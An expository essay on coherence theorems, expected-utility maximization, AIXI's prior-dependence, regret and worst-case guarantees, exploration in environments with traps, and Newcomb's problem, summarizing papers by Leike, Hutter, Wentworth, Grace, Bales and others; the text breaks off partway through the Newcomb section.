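An agent with a utility function over actions can still be useful. Imagine a purchasing program that gives utility 1 to histories in which it buys what a ruthless cost-cutter would buy, but pays full price whenever getting a discount would require lying to a supplier. It gives utility 0 to all other histories. The program is coherent and does useful work, although it spends more than it has to. So a coherence theorem cannot show that a useful machine must treat its conduct merely as a means to some final result. Developers might still find it hard to train a program to have such preferences, since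 a bill is easier to check than a negotiation, and programs without them might win more business. These reasons to worry about ruthless machines come from facts about training and markets, not from coherence theorems.

### A prior for every policy

Fixing the utility function in advance doesn't solve the problem, because a prior can do the same work. In the inspection example, accepting a batch only if the sampled unit is defective became admissible once each combination of batch and unit counted as a separate state. There is also a prior that makes it the best policy:

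| State | Prior | Accept if the unit is defective | Accept if the unit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good batch, unit works | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Good batch, unit is defective | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad batch, unit works | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad batch, unit is defective | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

With this prior, the perverse policy has an expected utility of 8 and the sensible one has 2. Always accepting and always rejecting each have 5. The prior gives every state a positive probability, so a policy that maximizes expected utility under it can't be dominated.

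This method works for any policy if each of its responses is right in some world. For each thing the agent might observe, we choose a world in which the policy's response would be right, and put most of the probability on that combination of world and observation.

An inspector with this prior believes that 80% of the units in a good batch are defective, which the original example ruled out by stipulating a rate of 10%. The inspector's guarantee also depended on the stipulated defect rates. When the inspector knows them, accepting the batch if the unit works averages at least 5 for each kind of batch, but with four separate states, every policy has a worst result of 0.

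A similar construction covers an agent that acts repeatedly. Suppose the agent produces an output after each input and cares only about its total reward, which is an ordinary utility function. For any policy, we can give the agent a prior under which the world ends after step *N* with probability 2^(−*N*), and the only reward is 1, paid at that moment if the last output was the one the policy prescribes. At every step, the agent thinks there is a one-half chance that its current output is its last, and the output affects the reward only if it is. Following the policy is therefore always optimal.

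### Every policy is admissible for AIXI

These priors are contrived to fit a policy. A natural response is to use a prior that is as neutral as possible. The best-known attempt at this is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives some probability to every computable environment, meaning roughly every environment that a program could simulate. AIXI maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

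Simpler environments get higher probabilities. If the shortest program for an environment is *K* bits long, the environment gets a weight of 2^(−*K*). A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which is formally a choice of universal Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because it changes the number of mistakes a predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

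They begin with a result that had looked like a point in AIXI's favor. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which is the same as being admissible when the states are all the computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too:

1. Suppose some policy dominates yours. It must do better than yours in at least one environment, so there is a sequence of events after which the two policies first act differently, at a time when rewards still count.
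2. Build a "buddy environment" that produces exactly those events. At the point where the policies diverge, it looks at the next action. If this is the action your policy takes, the reward is 1 forever. If it is anything else, the reward is 0 forever.
3. Both policies earn the same until they diverge. After that, yours earns everything and the rival earns nothing.
4. The rival therefore does worse than yours in the buddy environment, so it doesn't dominate your policy after all.

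For example, if your policy always pulls the left lever, and a rival policy pulls it twice and then switches to the right one, the buddy environment rewards whoever pulls left on the third turn. A program for this environment needs to store only a finite list of events and one action, so the environment is computable even if your policy isn't. The environment is also quite simple, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

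Guarantees don't distinguish between policies here either. Every policy has a guarantee of 0, because one of the computable environments gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does.

### The dogmatic prior

Admissibility was the weakest property anyone claimed for AIXI. AIXI also has, by definition, the highest expected reward under its own prior, but which policy achieves this depends almost entirely on the programming language used to define the prior. Leike and Hutter show that, for any policy a program could follow, some language gives AIXI a "dogmatic prior" that makes it stick to that policy.

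Let *ξ* be the mixture of all computable environments under an ordinary prior of AIXI's kind, and let π be the policy to enforce. The construction adds an environment *ν* that behaves exactly like *ξ* for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, *ν* sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new prior mixes the two in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number:

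*ξ′* = ½*ν* + (ε/2)*ξ*

While the agent follows π, *ν* and *ξ* predict the same observations, so the agent continues to give *ν* a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and *ξ* a probability of ε/(1 + ε). Deviating from π would yield 0 in *ν* and at most 1 in *ξ*, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than ε.

Suppose ε is 0.01, and π is always to pull the left lever. The agent is about 99% sure that pulling the right lever leads to hell. If it has learned that the left lever yields 0.02 on average, it will keep pulling that lever, even if the right one would have yielded 0.9. It updates correctly on everything it sees, its prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and it violates none of the coherence conditions. Even its beliefs about its own prospects are accurate, because AIXI learns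 to predict the value of the policy it is following, but it never learns what the right lever yields.

The threat works only on an agent that gives weight to later rewards. AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it considers only the next reward, because later punishment then has no effect on its choices. With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

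If the agent also has a finite lifetime, each policy is uniquely optimal for some prior of this kind. There is also an "indifference prior" for which all policies are optimal. To build it, Leike and Hutter choose a language in which every program starts with a random key as long as the agent's lifetime, and the key scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every sequence of scrambled actions is then equally likely whatever the agent does, so its actions don't affect the rewards it expects.

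This undermines a proposed measure of intelligence too. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the same kind of prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's language. But if the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to permanent reward, AIXI scores almost 0 and an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. Under some languages, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

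Leike and Hutter think these languages should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that programs translate easily between the chosen language and a reference language, which somebody would still have to choose. When ε is 0.01, translating a program from the ordinary language to the dogmatic one adds at most 7 bits. The number of bits added in the other direction depends on how hard the enforced policy is to describe, so this test would exclude complicated dogmas more readily than "always do nothing".

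The results show that an agent can be coherent whether its prior is good or bad, so coherence doesn't guarantee competence. They don show that a typical prior is this bad. The agent stays at the left lever because it doesn't explore, and the remedies for that involve making it take actions that aren't optimal under its prior.

### Caring only about the end

Wentworth has long objected to the claim that anything can pass for an expected utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, argue that coherence was never about whether some utility function over anything at all fits an agent, but about whether one over specified things does. (They exempt Shah from their complaint that the criticism reflects ignorance, since Shah knew it was misleading in isolation and was making a different point.)

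Wentworth used to specify these things as resources. If money is the resource and lives are the goal, for example, the hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's essay can't excuse inconsistent spending by redescribing the outcomes. In the comments under the post, Wentworth still considers this reply correct and adds that developers will train machines to be efficient with the resources people care about. A critic answers that a machine can prefer more of a resource to less without being anything like a maximizer of it, for instance by leaving many outcomes unranked.

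The toy theorem instead restricts which times matter. In it, a world passes through a series of positions. (Wentworth and Lorell call them "states", but the agent's actions affect them, unlike the states in the earlier tables.) The agent sees the current position and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next position. Only the final position has any value. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final positions are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

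Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and rooms A and B can both be reached from either door. A policy goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door.

1. From the front door, the policy takes A when it could have had B. If it is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B.
2. From the side door, it takes B when it could have had A, so B must be worth at least as much as A. The two are therefore equal.
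3. If the rooms lead on to other places, each is worth as much as the best final position the agent can reach from it. An optimal policy reaches that position, so the places where the policy ends up after A and after B must also be equal in value.
4. Other conflicting choices produce more of these equalities. If they link every final position to every other, all final positions have the same value.

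If the links don't connect every final position, the policy is optimal for an agent that cares where it ends up. For example, if we add a room C that both doors lead to but the policy never enters, the policy is optimal when A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0. In general, we can group the final positions that must have equal value and rank the groups by the policy's choices between them. These choices can't form a cycle, because groups in a cycle would have to be equal in value, so they would already be one group. Numbering the groups from lowest to highest therefore gives values that make the policy optimal.

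This result assumes that the agent gives no value to anything that happens before the final step. If it may also get rewards at earlier steps, we can again make any policy optimal by attaching a large enough reward to whatever the policy does. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence constrains an agent's behavior when the agent is trying to influence things long after it makes its decisions. A twitching robot can be a maximizer of twitches, but it can't be a maximizer of anything that will be true in ten years unless its twitches are well suited to bringing it about.

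The theorem also requires different routes to lead to the same final position. One commenter asked what happens if the final position records which door the agent used. Then "A by the front door" and "B by the side door" are two of four final positions, and the policy is optimal for an agent that values those two. Another commenter pointed out that if the agent always starts from one place and no two routes meet again, every route is the best way to wherever it leads. Wentworth and Lorell's restriction therefore excludes preferences over whole histories only if the final position doesn't record how the agent got there. This is an additional assumption, though a fair one for most things people want.

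The theorem involves no exploiter, which Wentworth and Lorell consider an advantage over money pumps. But whether the policy is a mistake still depends on what the agent prefers. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, always going to A dominates its policy. If instead A holds the egg and B the album from the earlier example, and the agent has a preferential gap between them, it loses nothing by taking one from the front and the other from the side. The theorem applies equally to both agents because it depends only on their choices, and Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that coherence is about preferences as revealed by choices.

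In a world this simple, maximizing expected utility does guarantee a good result, because the agent knows exactly where each action leads and can reach the best available final position. This guarantee depends on leaving out uncertainty, which Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem's most important limitation. They note that the proof fails if the agent can't see its current position. The theorem therefore puts no limits on priors, and it doesn't rule out the inspector's strange beliefs or AIXI's fear of hell.

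### Pressure on agents that already have goals

Grace takes almost the opposite approach to Wentworth and Lorell and looks inside the agent. Even if some utility function fits an agent's behavior, the agent may not have that utility function. If the twitching robot, which Grace calls Alex, in fact wants other things, and those wants conflict, then Alex is incoherent even if an observer can find a utility function that fits the twitching. If Alex notices the conflict and can fix it, Alex will start to behave differently.

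Another of Grace's examples is an assistant program that makes three purchases for its owner:

- It buys a gym membership for $5 a week.
- It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes.
- It accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

The owner now pays $6 for a membership without the morning access that the upgrade was meant to provide. This is fine if the program values agreeing to offers for its own sake. But if it values its owner having both a gym membership and money, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change, and its makers and competitors may give it others.

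Grace also thinks that Shah's argument proves less than people assume, because it concerns only what is logically possible. Coherence could make some behavior much more likely without making any behavior impossible. An agent that will trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about 12 as it becomes more coherent. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding dolphins. Since the more coherent agent wastes less, it will probably be better at getting what it already wanted, which makes it more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

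This is plausible, but Grace offers it as a set of hypotheses and doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It has not been strong enough to stop people from making the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. It also applies only where an agent has a conflict to remove. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal pressure to change, though its owner may object to how much it spends. An agent with a dogmatic prior has none either, because its actual beliefs and preferences are already consistent with each other.

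### What it costs to become coherent

An agent is under less pressure to become coherent when it would lose more by removing its incoherence than by keeping it. Bales argues that this is often the case, and so rejects the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

Satisfying the axioms has limited benefits because a money pump does harm only if someone operates it. An exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. If an agent's cyclic preferences involve a rare mineral, for example, only someone who has the mineral can exploit the cycle. An exploiter can also use other methods, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against the ones that mostly harm real victims, which are greater power, better information, threats and lies.

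On the other side, Bales lists three drawbacks of making an agent coherent. The same effort could have made it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets, which might save it more money. Calculating expected utilities also becomes intractable when the agent distinguishes very many states and actions. The agent can use a cruder picture of the world or approximate the calculation, but then it loses detail or accuracy.

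The third drawback arises when a machine designs its own successor. Suppose the machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C instead. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, which the original machine considers a change for the worse. The original machine therefore has a reason to leave the cycle in its successor's preferences, although Omohundro expected machines that can rewrite themselves to remove their own weaknesses.

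Bales also looks for evidence in institutions. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can give the board cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. Presumably the cycles rarely do much damage, or voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales admits that this evidence is far from decisive. Unlike a single machine, a board also has members who want a say.

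The weaker prediction that remains agrees fairly well with Grace's: exploitability will push advanced AI toward behaving like an expected utility maximizer, mainly in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to take advantage of it. To predict what such a machine will do, we would still need to know roughly what its preferences are, perhaps from studying how developers train current systems or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals. Bales notes that this removes much of the argument's original appeal, which was that it seemed to need so few assumptions. Knowing the machine's preferences may also be more useful than the expected utility model.

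Bales points out in a footnote that we would also need to know something about the machine's beliefs, since we can't predict anything from its utility function alone if its probabilities can be anything. Bales suggests assuming that the machine is fairly well calibrated and that its probabilities approximately follow the evidence. This would rule out the inspector's beliefs, because the inspector would soon notice that most units from good batches work. It would be less effective against a dogmatic prior if we judged calibration only by what the machine observes, since the machine never does the one thing that would show its prior is wrong.

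## How worst-case and regret guarantees are obtained

An agent with a dogmatic prior can be coherent and correctly predict everything it observes while receiving almost no reward. To guarantee good results, we need theorems that start from what the environment might do and hold whatever the agent believes. The simplest of these concerns the best guarantee available in a single decision.

### The minimax theorem

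In the original table, A yields 10 in s1 and 0 in s2, B yields 0 and 10, C yields 6 in both, and D yields 5 and 3. C guarantees 6. Randomizing can't improve on this, because each policy's two utilities add up to at most 12, so no mixture can average more than 6 in both states.

Adding up the utilities amounts to treating the states as equally likely, since a policy's expected utility is then half the sum. Other priors also limit what an agent can guarantee, but less tightly:

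| Prior probability of s1 | Best policy | Its expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 9 |
| 0.3 | B | 7 |
| 0.5 | C | 6 |
| 0.7 | A | 7 |
| 0.9 | A | 9 |

A policy that guarantees some amount has at least that expected utility under every prior, so no guarantee can exceed any number in the last column. According to the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, the tightest of these limits is exact. With finitely many states and policies, and an agent that may randomize, the best guarantee equals the lowest expected utility that the best policy can have under any prior:

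max over mixtures *q* of (min over states *s* of U(*q*, *s*)) = min over priors *p* of (max over policies *a* of U(*a*, *p*))

Both sides equal 6 here. To see why they always match, call the best guarantee *v*. On the earlier graph, the agent can't reach any point both above and to the right of (*v*, *v*). A straight line through (*v*, *v*) therefore separates the reachable shape from that region, and the line's slope gives a prior under which no policy has an expected utility above *v*.

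Statisticians call such a prior least favorable, because the expected payoff of an agent's best policy is lowest under it. In the table, every prior from 0.4 to 0.6 is least favorable. The policy with the best guarantee is always Bayes-optimal for a least favorable prior, since it gets at least *v* in every state and no policy averages more than *v* under that prior. Seeking the best guarantee in a decision is therefore compatible with coherence.

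Coherence doesn't require it, as we saw with the agent that is 90% confident of s1 and picks A. Even having a least favorable prior isn't enough. Without C, the best guarantee is an average of 5, which the agent gets by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B, and the least favorable prior is 1/2. An agent with that prior is indifferent between tossing the coin and taking A, which guarantees nothing.

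An agent can also become incoherent by seeking the best guarantee in each decision separately. In the earlier pair of decisions, the options yield (10, 0) and (0, 10), then (20, 0) and (0, 10), and the same unknown state governs both. To get the best guarantee in each, the agent tosses a fair coin in the first decision, averaging 5, and takes (20, 0) with probability 1/3 in the second, averaging 6.67. Its total averages 11.67 in either state. If it instead takes (0, 10) in the first decision and (20, 0) with probability 2/3 in the second, its total averages 13.33 in either state. The separate choices are dominated because the least favorable prior gives the first state probability 1/2 in the first decision and 1/3 in the second.

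### Repeated decisions with arbitrary losses

Suppose an agent chooses among *N* options in each of *T* rounds. After each choice, it learns every option's loss for that round, a number between 0 and 1. The losses need not follow any pattern. An opponent who knows the agent's policy may even set them, as long as the opponent does so before the agent's random draw for that round.

No policy can guarantee a low total loss, because every option might lose 1 in every round. The usual aim is therefore low regret, which is the agent's total loss minus that of the single option that turns out best. An agent that doesn't randomize can't guarantee low regret either, because the opponent can give a loss of 1 to whichever option the agent is about to pick and 0 to the rest. With two options, the agent loses *T* over *T* rounds while one of the options loses at most *T*/2, so the agent's regret is at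 least *T*/2.

The exponential-weights algorithm avoids this problem:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. When the losses appear, multiply each option's weight by *e*^(−*ηℓ*), where *ℓ* is its loss and *η* is the square root of (8 ln *N*)/*T*.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Whatever the losses are, the agent's expected regret is at most the square root of (*T*/2) ln *N*. For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, or 0.011 per round. Here *η* is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces an option's weight by about 4%. An option whose total loss is 100 higher than the best option's has about 1/73 of the best option's weight.

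The proof compares two estimates of the total weight *W* at the end:

- *W* is at least the weight of the best option, so ln *W* is at least −*ηL*, where *L* is that option's total loss.
- In each round, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least *η* times the agent's expected loss, minus *η*²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities. Since the total starts at *N*, ln *W* is at most ln *N* − *ηA* + *Tη*²/8, where *A* is the agent's total expected loss.

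Together they imply that *A* − *L* is at most (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8, and the chosen *η* makes this as small as possible.

No policy can do much better. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Over 10,000 rounds, every policy has an expected loss of 5,000, but the expected loss of whichever of the 10 options turns out best is about 77 lower, so no policy can guarantee an expected regret below about 77. If the agent sees only the loss of the option it picked, its worst-case regret must grow with the square root of *NT*, where *N* is the number of options and *T* is the number of rounds, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016).

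Coherence contributes little to these guarantees, as the same coin-toss prior shows. Every policy is Bayes-optimal under that prior, including one that always picks the option with the worst record so far. The prior gives every sequence of 0s and 1s positive probability, so no policy is dominated over those sequences either. Yet if one of two options always loses and the other never does, the policy that picks the worst record has regret of at least *T* − 1.

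### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Regret is a single number, but an agent may care about several averages at once. In 1956, David Blackwell worked out which combinations of long-run averages an agent can force. In each round, the agent and an opponent choose at the same time, and their choices produce a list of numbers. A set of such lists is approachable if the agent has a policy that brings the average of these lists as close to the set as we like in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

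Blackwell's theorem applies to closed convex sets, which include their boundary and every weighted average of their members. Such a set is approachable exactly when, for every mixture of actions the opponent might use, the agent has a reply whose average result lies in the set. The theorem is useful because the replies in this condition can depend on the opponent's mixture, but the agent can approach the set without knowing that mixture.

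Suppose an agent guesses each day whether it will rain. Let *x* be the share of days on which it is right and *f* the share of days with rain. The target is for *x* to be at least *f* and at least 1 − *f*, which means the agent does as well as someone who always guessed the more common weather. If the agent knew the chance of rain, it could meet the target by guessing the likelier weather, so the target is approachable. The agent can't force an accuracy of 0.6, because if a fair coin decides the weather, every way of guessing is right half the time.

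The policy steers the average toward the nearest point of the target:

- Suppose it rained on 60 of the first 100 days and the agent was right on 50. The average point is *x* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.6, and the nearest point of the target has both at 0.55.
- The agent needs a guess that won't let *x* fall further behind *f*. It guesses rain. If it rains, the counts of correct guesses and rainy days both go up by one, and if it's dry, neither does. The shortfall stays at 10 days, which is a shrinking share of the total.
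- If instead it had rained on 50 days and the agent had been right on 45, the nearest point would have *x* and *f* both at 0.5. The agent would then toss a fair coin, which is right half the time in any weather.

The distance from the target falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If the condition fails for some mixture, the opponent can keep the average away from the set by using that mixture in every round. The theorem therefore determines, for every closed convex set, whether the agent can make the average approach it. It also gives another proof that low regret is possible, with the regrets toward each of the *N* options as the list and the set of lists with no positive entries as the target.

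### Two doors

These results assume that a choice in one round doesn't limit what is possible in the next. Suppose instead that an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. Behind one door the reward is 1 at every step, and behind the other it is 0. If the agent takes the left door with probability *q*, its average regret per step is 1 − *q* if the left door is the good one and *q* if the right door is. One of these is at least 1/2, so no policy can guarantee an average regret below 1/2, however many steps the agent takes.

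In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They point out that some definitions of regret fail to detect it because they compare the agent with what another policy would have done in the situations the agent reached. An agent that has gone through the bad door then counts as successful, since nothing it could do afterward would earn more.

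Caution helps if the agent has a safe alternative, but an agent choosing between two unmarked doors has none. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments from 2026 in which the option with the highest reward might contain a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly favored mostly safe worlds kept choosing that option, while an agent that maximized its worst case over a set of probabilities avoided it. The cautious agent had substantially higher regret in worlds that were mostly safe.

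### Assumptions that exclude traps

The problem disappears if someone regularly returns the agent to the start, because it can then try each door once and take the better one from then on. Other researchers assume that the agent knows in advance which actions are catastrophic, or that it can recover from its mistakes.

Leike makes the last assumption precise. Suppose one agent follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected future rewards at the time of the switch approaches zero as the switch comes later. Leike proves that in recoverable environments, if an agent's expected shortfall from the best policy approaches zero, so does its average regret, given some conditions on how it discounts later rewards. The assumption is hard to satisfy if the agent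 always looks the same distance ahead, because the environment must then allow faster and faster recovery. It is easier to satisfy if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

Another approach is to limit the class of environments, and here coherence does contribute something. In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that if any policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, a Bayes-optimal policy does too. The proof takes three steps:

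1. Let *w* be the prior probability of the true environment. Then *w* times the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall there is at most its average shortfall over the whole class, weighted by the prior.
2. That average is no larger than any other policy's, because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward.
3. So the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment is at most 1/*w* times the average shortfall of any other policy.

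If some policy has an average shortfall of 0.001 and the true environment has a prior probability of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short by at most 0.1 in that environment. With the two doors, the prior probability *w* is 1/2 and every policy has an average shortfall of 1/2. The limit is therefore 1, which is already the largest possible shortfall.

Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, where what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy visits every situation infinitely often. An agent with *m* steps can act at random for about *m*^(2/3) of them, estimate how the environment works, and then act on the estimate. For a million steps, this means exploring for about 10,000. The shortfall per step shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the cube root of *m*, and the Bayes-optimal policy achieves the same rate when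 the class is finite. When rewards are discounted, the theorem holds only if the agent looks further and further ahead. Otherwise, as Leike notes, a dogmatic prior can lock the agent into a policy even in these environments.

Plaut and colleagues keep the traps but let the agent ask a mentor what to do. Their algorithm combines exponential weights with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent runs exponential weights over a set of possible policies and draws a proposed action.
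2. It checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks, and does what the mentor would do.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random moments, and uses these answers to update the weights.

Asking a mentor for help works if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, and if the mentor's policies are simple enough to learn. The agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help then both go to zero. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but acts separately, so an agent that took the bad door while the mentor took the good one would have nearly the largest possible regret.

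The bound on average regret can shrink extremely slowly, though. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound after *T* steps shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Cutting it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about 10^22 times as many when *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure the similarity of situations perfectly. Regret is also measured only against the mentor, who may not be very good.

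### Why AIXI stops exploring

Without any such assumption, researchers have looked for agents that at least learn to act well in the long run. They consider the gap between a policy's expected future reward and the best achievable from its current situation. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

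AIXI seemed a good candidate, since it gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. But that score is an average, so it is compatible with permanent failure in some environments, and the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does fail in this way. The argument, which Leike sets out in full, goes as follows:

1. In one environment, a safe lever pays 1/2 every time. A second lever starts a run of zeros, long enough to use up almost all the future reward that still matters to the agent, and then returns it to the levers.
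2. AIXI's prior gives this environment some probability *w* above zero. The environment is deterministic, so nothing that AIXI sees there can lower *w*. AIXI can therefore always expect at least *w*/2 from staying with the safe lever.
3. Suppose it pulled the second lever infinitely often. It learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its expectations at those moments would approach zero and eventually fall below *w*/2. It would then prefer the safe lever, which contradicts the supposition. So it pulls the second lever for the last time at some time *t*.
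4. Another computable environment is identical up to *t*, but after that the second lever pays 1 forever. AIXI never finds out. It earns 1/2 per step when it could have had 1.

Orseau's argument that AIXI fails applies to every prior that gives all computable environments positive probability, so a better programming language for AIXI wouldn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead attributes the failure to bad choices of prior.

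Sunehag and Hutter note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that a Bayesian agent can fail even with finitely many deterministic environments, all with positive prior probability. Suppose a safe lever always pays 0.5, and another lever either always pays 1 or always pays 0. The agent assigns probability 0.01 to the other lever paying 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the other lever once, and returning to the safe one if it pays 0, is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.46 on average. Staying with the safe lever is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries the other one.

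An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the best environment consistent with its observations. It pulls the unknown lever immediately, then either earns 1 forever or goes back after losing one step. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such agents are asymptotically optimal when the class of environments is finite or, more generally, compact.

### What added exploration achieves

For larger classes, the remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Lattimore and Hutter showed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that an agent much like AIXI but with added exploration is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments for some ways of discounting. They also showed that no computable agent can achieve this, and that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. A deterministic agent must keep exploring in case something has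 changed, and it is certain to lose reward each time it explores. An agent that explores at random can keep the probability of exploring at any given moment small.

Later agents use randomness in different ways:

| Agent | How it explores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, then draws again | Expected gap shrinks to zero |
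| Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner | Explores with higher probability when it expects to learn more | Strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks only a bounded distance ahead |
| AIQI | Takes a random action with a small fixed probability | Gap eventually stays below a chosen *ε* |

Leike proved the result for Thompson sampling. If the agent samples an environment that is too optimistic, it receives less reward than expected and learns from the shortfall. If it samples one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing, but it eventually samples a more accurate one and finds that rewards are higher than the pessimistic one implied. In recoverable environments, its average regret also shrinks to zero.

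*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the inquisitive agent. Before this paper, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modeling the environment as AIXI does. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the correct prediction of its rewards. This assumption is delicate because the rewards depend on the agent's own behavior, but a known mathematical construction satisfies it. If *ε* is 0.1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the proof allows at most one random draw per 1,000 steps. Kim and Lee also repair an earlier proof about Self-AIXI,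 a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, by adding the same kind of exploration. By contrast, every deterministic policy, including AIXI, fails for any *ε* below 1/4.

AIQI doesn't share the property that Hutter proved for Bayes-optimal policies. If another policy generated AIQI's history, AIQI may learn the value of continuing with that policy instead of the value of acting well. AIXI can learn to act well from such a history if the other policy explored enough. Leike says Hutter's theorem has caused great confusion because a 2005 statement of it isn't very explicit about how the histories are generated.

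Thompson sampling can have higher regret than a Bayes-optimal agent because it explores more. In one of Leike's examples, the first of 101 levers always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If an agent discounts later rewards enough, staying with the first lever is Bayes-optimal and results in a regret of 1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 50.

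Where mistakes are permanent, exploration may lose the agent everything it has. If one of AIQI's two actions is always fatal, and it takes a random action once in 1,000 steps, it will take the fatal one after about 2,000 steps on average, even if it has learned never to choose it deliberately. It can still be asymptotically optimal, because every policy is equally good for an agent in a trap. Leike and Hutter point out that one of the weakly optimal agents has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike concludes that in an environment with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal, because an agent that refuses to enter a possible trap might be missing a large reward.

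## Optimality when the environment predicts the agent

Dominance and regret both compare the utilities of different policies in the same state. This comparison can mislead if the state depends on the agent's choice. Suppose a student gets a utility of 10 from passing an exam and 0 from failing it, and studying reduces utility by 1. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying is better by 1 in each, so it dominates studying. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.8, its expected utility is 7, compared with 2 for not studying.

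The student should instead list facts that studying doesn't change:

| State | Probability | Study | Don't study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 0.2 | 9 | 10 |
| Would pass only by studying | 0.6 | 9 | 0 |
| Would fail either way | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |

Now neither policy dominates the other, and the averages are still 7 and 2. So dominance is a reason to reject a policy only if the states are independent of the choice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* explains that "independent" could mean that the choice has no causal effect on the state, or that it gives no evidence about the state. The table can satisfy both requirements, but the two conflict when somebody has predicted the choice.

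### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

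| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average with a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

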